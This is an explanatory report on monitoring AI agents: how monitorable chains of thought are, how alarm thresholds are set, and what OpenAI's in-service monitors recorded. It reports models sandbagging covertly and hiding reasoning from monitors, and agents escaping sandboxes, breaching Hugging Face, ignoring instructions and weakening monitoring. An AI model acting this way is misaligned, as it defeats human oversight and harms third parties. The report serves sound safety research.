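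The tests with hints also have a labelling problem. The experimenters run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. Suppose a hint has no influence, but by chance the hinted answer appears six times with it and four times without. The experimenters would then mark the monitor wrong for missing an influence that didn't exist. Guan, Wang and colleagues traced an apparent fall in monitorability during one training run to such noise. They now use 60% of the test runs to decide whether the hint had an effect, and the rest to score the monitor.

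*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where a model's written reasoning was unreliable even though the model needed it to reach the answer. A model can write the steps it needs while leaving out a factor that influenced the result.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September it released GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested this by using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and varying what the monitor could read.

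| What the monitor read | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower monitorability at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher monitorability |
| Everything | Lower monitorability at most lengths |

Most of the fall for the chain of thought came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two tests where a change to the task shifted Astra's answers and the reasoning gave a plausible justification unrelated to the change. The improvement for actions is less reassuring than it looks, since in one test Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding its violations.

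OpenAI also measured how well the models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might also be able to leave things out of its reasoning. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra could also solve much harder maths problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing any reasoning. Astra could solve problems that the institute rated at 30.9 minutes half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. The institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

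Training a model against a signal that a monitor reads can make the signal uninformative, so OpenAI tries not to grade chains of thought during training. OpenAI does not think such grading explains Astra's decline, which it found was correlated with the model's growing ability to act without written reasoning. If that ability is the cause, further capability gains could weaken the signal even if developers never train against it.

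In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers Astra better behaved, and other tests support this. But to the extent that the flags depended on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra's chain of thought showed less of its misbehaviour.

OpenAI then instructed the models to misbehave without being noticed. These tests show whether Astra can do this, not how often it would. When the secret task was sabotage, a monitor with access to everything, including tool calls, detected almost all of it. Such a monitor also always detected when Astra secretly worked on maths problems that required long written reasoning. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much worse. In one experiment, their detection rate fell when Astra knew about the monitor, even without an instruction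 to hide.

Sandbagging was much harder to detect. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that this was deliberate. A monitor reading the chain of thought detected nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of the company's regular monitoring, which reads everything, detected almost none from either model. A deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer and, unlike sabotage, doesn't change the state of a server, so a monitor can use only the two most distant signals. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

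## Setting the alarm threshold for AI behaviour

Choosing an alarm threshold for AI behaviour is hardest when the harm is rare, because safe cases then vastly outnumber unsafe ones.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose a company's AI system handles ten million sessions, and one in a million is harmful. The monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it catches 9.5 of the ten harmful sessions and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

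The next table shows how this result depends on the base rate, the share of sessions that are harmful. The monitor is the same in every row.

| Base rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two, as in a balanced test set | 4,750,000 | 5,000 | 99.9% |
| One in 1,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| One in 100,000 | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| One in a million | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

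At the lowest base rate, improving the detection rate hardly helps. Catching all ten harmful sessions would add only 0.5 real alarms on average, while halving the false alarm rate would remove 5,000 false alarms. The false alarm rate would have to be about one in a million for half the alarms to be real.

The false alarm rate also has to refer to the right unit, such as a single check or a whole session. If a monitor checks 100 steps in a session, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, then 9.5% of safe sessions will raise at least one. In 10 million safe sessions, that is about 950,000 with a false alarm, instead of the 10,000 expected if 0.1% were the rate per session. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a 5% false alarm rate per check becomes 40% over ten checks.

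Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on what each one triggers. They do little harm if each only triggers a second automatic check, as in Anthropic's system, but they lock out 10,000 innocent customers if each one locks an account.

### Physical limits and chosen tolerances

A reactor's trip setpoint is based on the point at which the fuel may be damaged, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. A classifier's score has no such point, so someone has to choose how many missed violations or false alarms to tolerate.

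Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a framework in which an organisation sets a maximum risk for each of three parts of an AI system: its data, its hardware and its model. The true risks generally cannot be observed, so the framework estimates them from the system's behaviour. An operator would then compare each estimate with the maximum that the organisation chose.

A monitor's test results can also depend on what rate of misaligned answers counts as dangerous. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts this rate during training. Setting the danger level at 5% gave the best overall score, but the researchers adopted 6%, which scored almost as well and gave a lower missed detection rate. No physical change occurs in a model at 6%. Some of the improvement may come from the definition itself, since a model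 with 5.5% misaligned answers no longer counts as dangerous and passing it is no longer a missed detection.

### Choosing by cost or by a budget

One way to justify a threshold is by cost. If *p* is the probability that a case is harmful, flagging it is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

*p* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

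Suppose it costs the retailer £5 to have somebody check a held email and £5,000 to deal with an improper disclosure. The retailer should then hold any email with more than about a 0.1% chance of improper disclosure.

This works only if *p* is a real probability, which a classifier's score usually isn't. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases gives a score of 0.5 when the evidence points neither way. But if one case in a million is harmful in actual use, a case that scores 0.5 has only a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

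Kramár and colleagues used weights instead of money when they set the threshold for their Gemini probes. They gave a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary requests, 5 to the missed detection rate, and 2 to the false alarm rate on harmless security questions. They reasoned that attacks are rare and that it is acceptable to flag a harmless security question occasionally. Because the weights apply to rates, how much one missed attack counts relative to one false alarm depends on how common attacks are. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a missed attack counts about 100 times as much as a false alarm on an ordinary request, even though the false alarm rate has ten times the weight. If one in a million is, it counts about 100,000 times as much.

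A company that can't estimate the harm from a missed violation can start from the number of false alarms its reviewers can check. If they can check 1,000 of the ten million sessions, the false alarm rate can be at most 0.01%. The company scores a large sample of safe sessions and sets the threshold so that only 0.01% of them would raise an alarm. This method is the easiest to apply because it needs no examples of harm.

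A false alarm budget also doesn't show how many cases a monitor will miss. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained monitors to warn that an AI agent was about to fail its task, and set each threshold for a false alarm budget of 10%. The monitors caught 93% of failures on one collection of tasks but only 56% on another. One of Gao's probes predicted whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted in its data, and had an AUROC of 92% on single attempts. But with a false alarm budget of 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction.

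### Why a 0.1% bound needs 999 examples

A threshold that meets its budget on a sample may exceed it later if the sample was favourable by chance. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that corrects for this. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to monitors that score a model's output at every step. A low score means danger, so the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ.

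To limit false alarms, they collect *n* outputs known to be safe and find the share *R* of them that would raise an alarm at each possible threshold. They then choose the largest λ for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the false alarm rate they are willing to accept. If *k* of the *n* outputs raise a false alarm, then *R* is *k*/*n*, and the rule becomes

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε

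The extra 1 counts the next output. Suppose λ equals the lowest score among the *n* safe outputs, so none of them raises an alarm. The next safe output will raise an alarm only if it scores lower than all of them. If all *n* + 1 outputs come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in *n* + 1.

For a bound of 0.1%, a threshold that raises no false alarms in a sample of *n* outputs passes only if 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.001, so the sample needs at least 999 outputs. With fewer, no threshold passes, however good the monitor is. If one of the outputs raises a false alarm, the sample needs at least 1,999.

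The same rule can limit missed detections if *n* counts only unsafe outputs and *k* counts those that the monitor misses. The developer then chooses the smallest λ that passes. A 0.1% bound on misses requires at least 999 unsafe outputs, and the monitor has to catch all of them.

Safe outputs are easy to collect, but failures may not be. If one session in a million is harmful, a company would have to search about a billion sessions to find 999 failures. It also couldn't rely on the monitor to find them, because the sample would then leave out the failures that the monitor misses. Developers can plant failures instead, but the bound then covers only failures like the planted ones. A looser bound of 5% needs only 19 failures, if the monitor catches them all.

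The bound is also an average over all the samples a developer might have drawn. With 999 safe outputs and no false alarms, there is about a 37% chance that the true false alarm rate of the chosen threshold is above 0.1%. A stricter version of the bound limits that chance, and Gao gives the minimum sample size it requires. The table compares the two versions, assuming no errors in the sample.

| Bound on the error rate | Examples needed for the average to meet it | Examples needed for 95% confidence in the chosen threshold |
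|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The examples have to be independent, so ten runs of one task don't count as ten examples. In a test with web-browsing agents, Gao had many recorded steps but only 23 independent kinds of task with safe runs. That was too few for a 10% bound at 95% confidence, so Gao set no threshold, although the probe had an AUROC of 87%.

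Schirmer and colleagues knew of no other monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed a missed detection rate. In robotics, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a method that tests 181 candidate thresholds against two limits, one on alarms in successful runs and one on failures that the monitor misses or detects too late. If the scores of successful and failed runs overlap too much, no threshold can meet both limits.

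### Sequential alarms

Schirmer and colleagues' monitor reacts to the single worst score in a run. A sequential alarm adds up evidence from all the scores so far. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this with the ratio of how likely the observed scores would be in a failing run to how likely they would be in a successful one.

Suppose a verifier, a model that judges each step, gives a low score to 60% of steps in failing runs and 20% of steps in successful ones, independently at each step. A low score is three times as likely in a failing run, so it multiplies the ratio by 3. A high score is half as likely (40% against 80%), so it multiplies the ratio by ½. If the ratio starts at 1, the scores low, low, high, low, low take it to 3, 9, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5.

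In a successful run, the ratio's expected value after each step equals its current value, because 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × ½ = 1. The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, a result known as Ville's inequality. An alarm set at 20 will therefore give a false alarm in at most 5% of successful runs, however many steps they have. In the example, the alarm would go off at the fifth step.

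In practice nobody knows the two distributions, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio from a few hundred labelled runs. An error in the estimate can break the guarantee, so their preferred version sets the threshold from a separate sample of successful runs. The minimum sample sizes in the table then apply again.

### Tests on mathematics and harmful conversations

Schirmer and colleagues compared simple thresholds with sequential alarms. In the first test, two language models worked through mathematical problems step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral 7B solved 26%. A separate model, trained to judge mathematical reasoning, scored every step. The researchers set limits of between 5% and 50% on the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct solutions that were flagged.

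The simple thresholds stayed within their limits. So did the sequential alarms, except that the version without a separately calibrated threshold exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. The sequential alarms tended to catch more wrong solutions, but much later. The simple thresholds raised alarms about halfway through the solution on average. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite on similar problems, where their method stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average and simpler methods took at least 6.8. This may be because Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the failures that each method caught, which makes a method look slower if it also catches difficult cases near the end.

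The second test used red-teaming conversations, in which people deliberately tried to get harmful replies from a model. A general-purpose safety classifier scored each turn, and every monitor that used its scores caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations. On another collection of harmful replies, the monitors used a classifier trained for that collection and for judging unfinished text, and they caught nearly all of the replies.

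In the third test, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the trained verifier for mathematics with the lowest probability that Mistral had given to any token in each step, which takes almost no computation to obtain. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions when they used the trained verifier and about half when they used token probabilities.

When the researchers limited missed detections instead, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms. None of these tests came near the rates that rare harms require. A 5% false alarm rate on ten million sessions would produce 500,000 false alarms.

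### Tuning for a known or an unknown threat

All these methods set the threshold on examples that are supposed to resemble what the monitor will encounter. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied what happens when the examples don't. They combined four scoring methods, two kinds of network and three collections of images to build 24 monitors, each meant to reject the images that its image classifier got wrong. They tested each monitor against nine threats, including unfamiliar objects, blur and small alterations designed to cause errors.

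They tuned every threshold on four sets of images: normal images alone, normal images plus the threat the monitor would later face, normal images plus the eight other threats, and all of these together. In 116 of the 864 runs (13%), the chosen threshold rejected every test image.

The cause was F1, the score they used to compare thresholds. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of rejections that are justified, but does not count correct answers accepted. Suppose the network gets 600 of 1,000 tuning images wrong. A monitor that rejects 390 of the wrong answers and 80 of the 400 correct ones has an F1 of 0.73. Rejecting everything gives 0.75, so the tuning procedure selects a useless monitor. Dang and colleagues corrected this by balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers, or by replacing F1 with the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct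 answers accepted. That mean is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

Thresholds worked best when tuned on the same threat the monitor would later face. Adding the other eight threats to the tuning data removed this advantage, because they diluted the relevant examples. When the threat was unknown, adding a collection of other threats was no better than tuning on normal images alone with the geometric mean, and was worse on one of the two main measures. The researchers conclude that earlier tests may have overstated how well monitors handle unforeseen threats, since many of them tuned and evaluated monitors on the same kind of data.

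*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes thresholds for checking an AI agent's tool calls. The researchers set the thresholds on three groups of tools and tested them on a fourth. A fixed single threshold kept within a 2% budget in 14 of 24 conditions, while separate thresholds for the different fields of a call, set by conformal risk control, kept within it in all 24. When the wording of the test cases changed as well, a fixed threshold exceeded its budget until the researchers reset it on new examples.

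### What breaks the guarantees

Conformal risk control assumes that future cases come from the same source as the examples. Gao's experiment shows that this assumption can fail even when the agent stays the same. Thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20% on new tasks. If the new tasks had been like the old ones, the chance of a rate of at least 18.7% would have been about 1 in 570.

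Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, set thresholds for withholding a language model's doubtful answers. When Kotte applied these thresholds to a different dataset, the error rate among the answers that got through exceeded the permitted level in 14 of 16 cases. In these cases the model's error rate before any answers were withheld was already above the target, so even a perfect monitor would have to withhold some answers. For example, if a model is wrong 24% of the time and the target is 10%, the monitor has to withhold at least 15.6% of the answers.

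Updating the model can change a monitor's false alarm rate even when its users stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept activation probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the language model with an updated version. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.6 percentage points, because it measures only whether harmful prompts score above harmless ones. An update that raises every score by the same amount keeps that order but pushes harmless prompts over the threshold. Running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold brought the false alarm rate back to its target. This needs no new labels, but it doesn't show how many harmful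 prompts the reset monitor catches.

Sequential alarms can also detect such changes, but they take a long time to detect small ones. In simulations reported in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), one such alarm detected a 15-point rise in the error rate in nearly every run, typically after about 700 steps. It detected a 2-point rise in only 31% of runs, typically after about 5,000 steps.

The monitor itself can cause the change. A security specialist whose harmless question gets refused will probably rephrase it, so the questions that reach the monitor next month will differ from those in the sample. Developers may also train a model until the failures the monitor catches become rare. As in the driving simulation, the failures that remain may be harder to detect, and a bound calculated from the old ones doesn't apply to them. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes don't significantly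 reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

Disputed labels cause the most trouble when the bound on the miss rate is strict. Suppose 999 cases in a sample are labelled as failures, but ten of them are harmless. To meet a 0.1% bound, the monitor has to flag those ten too, which may require a threshold that flags a great deal of ordinary behaviour. The developer could remove the cases that look mislabelled, but some of those may be real failures. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels explain part of their monitors' poor results.

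A guarantee on the missed detection rate applies only to the unit that was labelled, such as a message or a conversation. If the unit is a message, a harmful project spread over 50 innocent-looking messages contains no unsafe message, so a monitor can pass all of it without exceeding the guaranteed rate. Labelling whole conversations solves this for harm within one conversation, but the developer then needs 999 harmful conversations, and an alarm at the end of a conversation may come too late. Huang and colleagues trained monitors to predict failure over different numbers of future steps. Monitors that looked further ahead gave earlier warnings but caught fewer failures on some tasks.

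### A better threshold or a better signal

Researchers disagree about whether to focus on improving a monitor's signal or its threshold. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the signal limits how good a monitor can be, since replacing the verifier mattered far more in their tests than replacing the method of setting the threshold. Dang and colleagues stress that a good monitor with a poor threshold can still leave a system unsafe.

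Sadhuka and colleagues' results seem to favour improving the decision rule. On one set of questions, with false alarms limited to 40%, their method caught 78% of failing runs, while a calibrated threshold on the same verifier's scores caught 36%. Part of the difference arises because their method came closer to the limit, with a false alarm rate of 31% against 12%. Their method also combined the verifier's scores into a new quantity before applying a threshold, and one could equally call that quantity a better signal.

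Moving a threshold only trades missed detections for false alarms. If harmful cases score no higher than the most suspicious harmless ones, no threshold can catch them at a low false alarm rate. For rare harms, the signal therefore has to separate harmful cases from those few harmless ones, which AUROC hardly reflects. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a probe specifically for false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 93.4% to 91.8%, but with a 10% false alarm limit it caught 81% of cases instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for a 5% limit cut detection from 72% to 57%.

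When harm is rare, the signal is usually harder to get right than the threshold. Shire and Kim could repair a bad threshold with stored harmless prompts, but overlapping scores call for a different monitor or a more direct measurement. The threshold still matters, as the rise from 1% to 15% shows. Gao's analysis helps developers tell which problem they have. If they have too few independent examples to set a threshold, they need more labelled data. If they have enough examples but no threshold catches a useful share of failures within the budget, they need a better signal, because more data of the same kind won't help. If the threshold worked on the sample but fails on new cases, the sample no longer represents how the system is used, and they have to calibrate again.

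## Records from AI monitors in service

Some developers now publish figures from monitors that check real work instead of test cases. OpenAI has disclosed a lot about the monitors on its own agents, which it changed repeatedly during 2026 as problems came up.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI's employees use coding agents that can access some of the company's internal systems, including the code and documentation for its safeguards. In March 2026, the company described a monitor that uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to read these agents' tool calls and chain of thought. According to IT Brief Australia, the monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends, assigns it a category and a severity level, and alerts the teams that investigate.

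Over five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. It rated none at the highest severity and about 1,000 as moderate, many from deliberate tests by employees. That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read every one. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, about one session in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert.

These figures cover only the agents that the monitor was watching. In March, OpenAI put its coverage at 99.9% of internal coding traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside review that summer that concentrated on coverage. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports the reviewers' estimates that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, but only about 75% to 94% of other internal agent traffic from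 the stronger models was. About 10% of the Codex traffic that the monitor should have checked between May and July may still have escaped review, according to *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report by Diario TI.

### Pausing a whole session

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for days. In one evaluation, employees told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then published its work. OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like this one.

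The company's existing controls checked one action at a time and either allowed it, blocked it or prompted the user. A long-running agent can take steps that each look acceptable but lead to an outcome nobody would have approved, so the new monitor checks the whole session so far. The three-state monitor for customer data also evaluates an action based on what came before it.

If the session seems to be heading past a limit, the monitor can pause it and alert the user, who examines it and may let it continue. The session stays paused until the user responds, so a slow response only delays the work. The weakness is that the user who decides whether to resume also wants the job finished, and may stop examining the session closely after a few false alarms. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

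When OpenAI replayed earlier misbehaviour, the new safeguards caught considerably more of it, and the company judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one of them, an agent explored other machines assigned to its user without a good reason, and tried and failed to enter some belonging to other employees. Another company might have rated that miss as more severe.

### The Hugging Face incident

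Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on the evaluations involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most capable models and on the reinforcement learning of those models, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. It considered these the riskiest workloads and did not monitor all of the other runs in which a model could use tools.

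An earlier alert had not stopped the work either. The people who saw it did not halt the agents or report it to their superiors.

A more accurate classifier would not have prevented either failure, because in the first case nothing was measured and in the second the warning got no response. Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar gap. The car was a Volvo, and its built-in emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Such gaps are hard for the people involved to notice, since an evaluation without a monitor produces the same empty list of alerts as one in which nothing went wrong.

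By 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools for any purpose. The company estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that monitoring covers all internal deployments that use tools.

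### Four layers and a pager

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) presents the enlarged system as four layers followed by a human response. Diario TI and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describe how each layer works.

| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activations | Flags possible problems cheaply and accepts many false alarms |
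| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulated evaluations |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's full history, with the option of running code in isolation | Reconstructs what happened |
| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents | Compares the transcript with outside evidence and decides whether to alert a person |

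Layer 2 has two investigators. One looks for security incidents that need intervention, and the other looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. Layer 3 covers only sensitive workloads. For other workloads, the security investigator can alert people directly.

Each layer uses more computing power than the one before and examines evidence closer to the actual harm. This order saves money, but it leaves the network logs, which are the most direct evidence, until last. The system can therefore use the logs only to check suspicions that began with activations or text. An agent whose reasoning looked innocent would not reach the layer that compares its account with the logs. OpenAI reduces this risk at the first layer by passing on a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. Two of the most important workloads, the training of frontier models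 (the company's most capable) and internal Codex use, skip the probes and go straight to layer 1.

The layers also combine differently from the channels of a reactor. Two-out-of-four voting can survive the failure of a channel because the others still vote. In a layered AI monitor, every layer normally has to pass a case on before anyone learns of it. This removes false alarms well, but misses accumulate. If each of four layers passed on 90% of the real violations that reached it, people would learn of only about 66%.

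For frontier training and Codex, layer 1 runs each time the agent ends a turn and hands back control, and each time it condenses its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, which would limit the delay in long turns.

The system's high-priority security alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging is on. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from leaving paging on everywhere.

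| Workload | When an alert can page somebody |
|---|---|
| Training of frontier models | At any hour |
| Other monitored traffic | During working hours |
| Internal Codex use | Never, because paging is off |

Fort Totten shows why a company might switch off its pager outside working hours. Controllers who received 8,000 alarms a week had little chance of noticing the one that mattered, and engineers who are woken every night for nothing will also stop paying attention. But if a violation happens at night, switching off the pager has much the same effect as setting the threshold too high to reach. If an alert went out at 6 p.m. on Friday, an engineer who starts work at 9 a.m. on Monday would not see it for 63 hours.

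When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. According to Diario TI, alerts page staff only during working hours for everything except frontier training and internal Codex use. If that includes evaluations, like the one the July agents were running in, a breach could happen over a weekend before anyone read an alert sent 30 hours earlier.

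Monitoring worked better in one live case in September, when a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened the containment. The case shows that the system can work on a real escape, but it is limited evidence of how the system would handle a similar escape outside training, where OpenAI's paging is less complete.

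### A pause that depends on people

OpenAI's August rule applies to alerts about a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause" the activity.

The rule rightly requires a pause when there is doubt. The Washington Metro's software, by contrast, cleared an alarm after a minute if nobody responded. But the August rule still depends on people acting, so it is not yet a fail-safe mechanism. A gas valve closes when the current stops, whether or not anybody is there, but the agents keep working if everyone sleeps through the page or each team assumes that another is dealing with it.

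A timer that pauses the work unless somebody dismisses the alert would fix this. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still building one, with a 30-minute limit. According to NDTV Profit, some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically. Both reports may be right if the automatic pause so far covers only certain alerts.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a service that can carry out an automatic pause. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Every research job receives an identifier, and each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. A researcher or a monitoring system can issue a stop instruction, and Control Room begins refusing the job's requests within 35 seconds. OpenAI is working to remove this delay, which arises because the system stores recent permissions for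 a short time to cope with the number of requests.

If Control Room itself breaks down, the system denies every request, so it fails safe like the boiler's gas valve. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, this protection already covered research on frontier models at launch, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other work within days.

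Control Room fails safe, but it doesn't make the monitors fail safe. A job keeps its permission until a stop instruction arrives, and a monitor won't send one if it has crashed or if, as in July, nobody has switched it on. OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, and it could close this gap by making approval depend on a working monitor. A stronger version would let the permission lapse unless the monitor kept sending an all-clear, as in the retailer's mail queue. Every monitor outage would then stop research, so the company might hesitate to adopt this rule, but it would also have a strong reason to keep its monitors working.

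All of this assumes that agents can't interfere with the monitor. But in October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened parts of its monitoring during two internal coding tasks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may continue after it loses access to the model. If an agent has already started a program that copies files, somebody may have to stop that program separately. CIOL adds that the 35 seconds begin only when the stop instruction arrives. Suppose a check comes 30 minutes after a violation, paging the team takes another 15, and the team uses its full 30 minutes to decide. The agents have then had 75 minutes, and eliminating the last 35 seconds would hardly matter, though it matters much more when the monitor gives the instruction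 itself.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

OpenAI's March monitor reviewed sessions after they had ended, and the company described checks before an action as a possible later step. The July publication on GitHub shows that review after the fact can come too late to contain a leak. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The leaked material was a useful method for training small models, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

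Blocking also has drawbacks. If an agent acts every ten seconds and a check takes five, checking before each action makes the agent's work take 50% longer. A review half an hour later doesn't slow the agent, but lets it take 180 more actions first. A monitor that blocks also has to decide quickly, using only the evidence available before the action. A later review can cover what followed, compare it with the network logs and use several minutes of computing on one doubtful case. A false alarm that blocks an action interrupts somebody's work, while one in a later review only uses a reviewer's time.

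Training adds another reason to review afterwards, because a model that loses reward for what a monitor reads may learn to hide it. OpenAI therefore runs its monitors separately from the training process. When they flag an attempt, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data. It can still intervene, and the September escape led to a pause of the whole programme. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that blocking also limits what the company can learn about how models would act without the safeguard.

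The choice can vary by action. The retailer could keep its queue for outgoing mail and let the agent look up orders freely while a slower monitor reads the log. This depends on a reliable list of actions that are hard to reverse, and people will sometimes leave one out. OpenAI's session monitor is a different compromise, which may fail to stop the first suspicious step but can prevent later ones.

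OpenAI's monitoring of customers' agents relies more on automatic intervention. It applies when customers use the models that OpenAI considers most dangerous for cybersecurity with tools. Where the software supports it, the monitor can pause a conversation and show the user why, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security staff. OpenAI does not routinely pass these cases to its own reviewers. The monitor also has less information. Some customers have an agreement that OpenAI keeps none of their data, which can limit how much of the history the monitor receives, and the monitor does not cover one of the two interfaces through which programmers reach the models.

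### Figures from other developers

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published how many of its monitor's alarms were right, a figure missing from OpenAI's disclosures. It reviewed 610 flagged sessions and confirmed 21 cases, which is 3.4%, or one in 29. This is a respectable result for a rare kind of misbehaviour. At a base rate of one in 100,000, the monitor in the earlier example produced one real alarm in about 106. Whether 29 reviews per case is practical depends on how long each takes. At ten minutes each, Snowflake's 610 reviews would have taken about 100 hours.

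Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes the monitors on the company's internal agents. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found several weaknesses in those monitors, but none that severely undermined the risk report's main claims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* draws partly on information that developers shared about their internal agents and safeguards. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed to METR's report, which documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

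| Source of the figures | Cases | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding-agent monitor, five months to March 2026 | About 1,000 moderate alerts, none at the highest severity | Tens of millions of sessions |
| Snowflake | 21 confirmed cases | 610 flagged sessions reviewed |
| Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous replies | 0.050% of queries flagged | One month of traffic to one model |
| METR's report on several developers | 44 incidents | No total |

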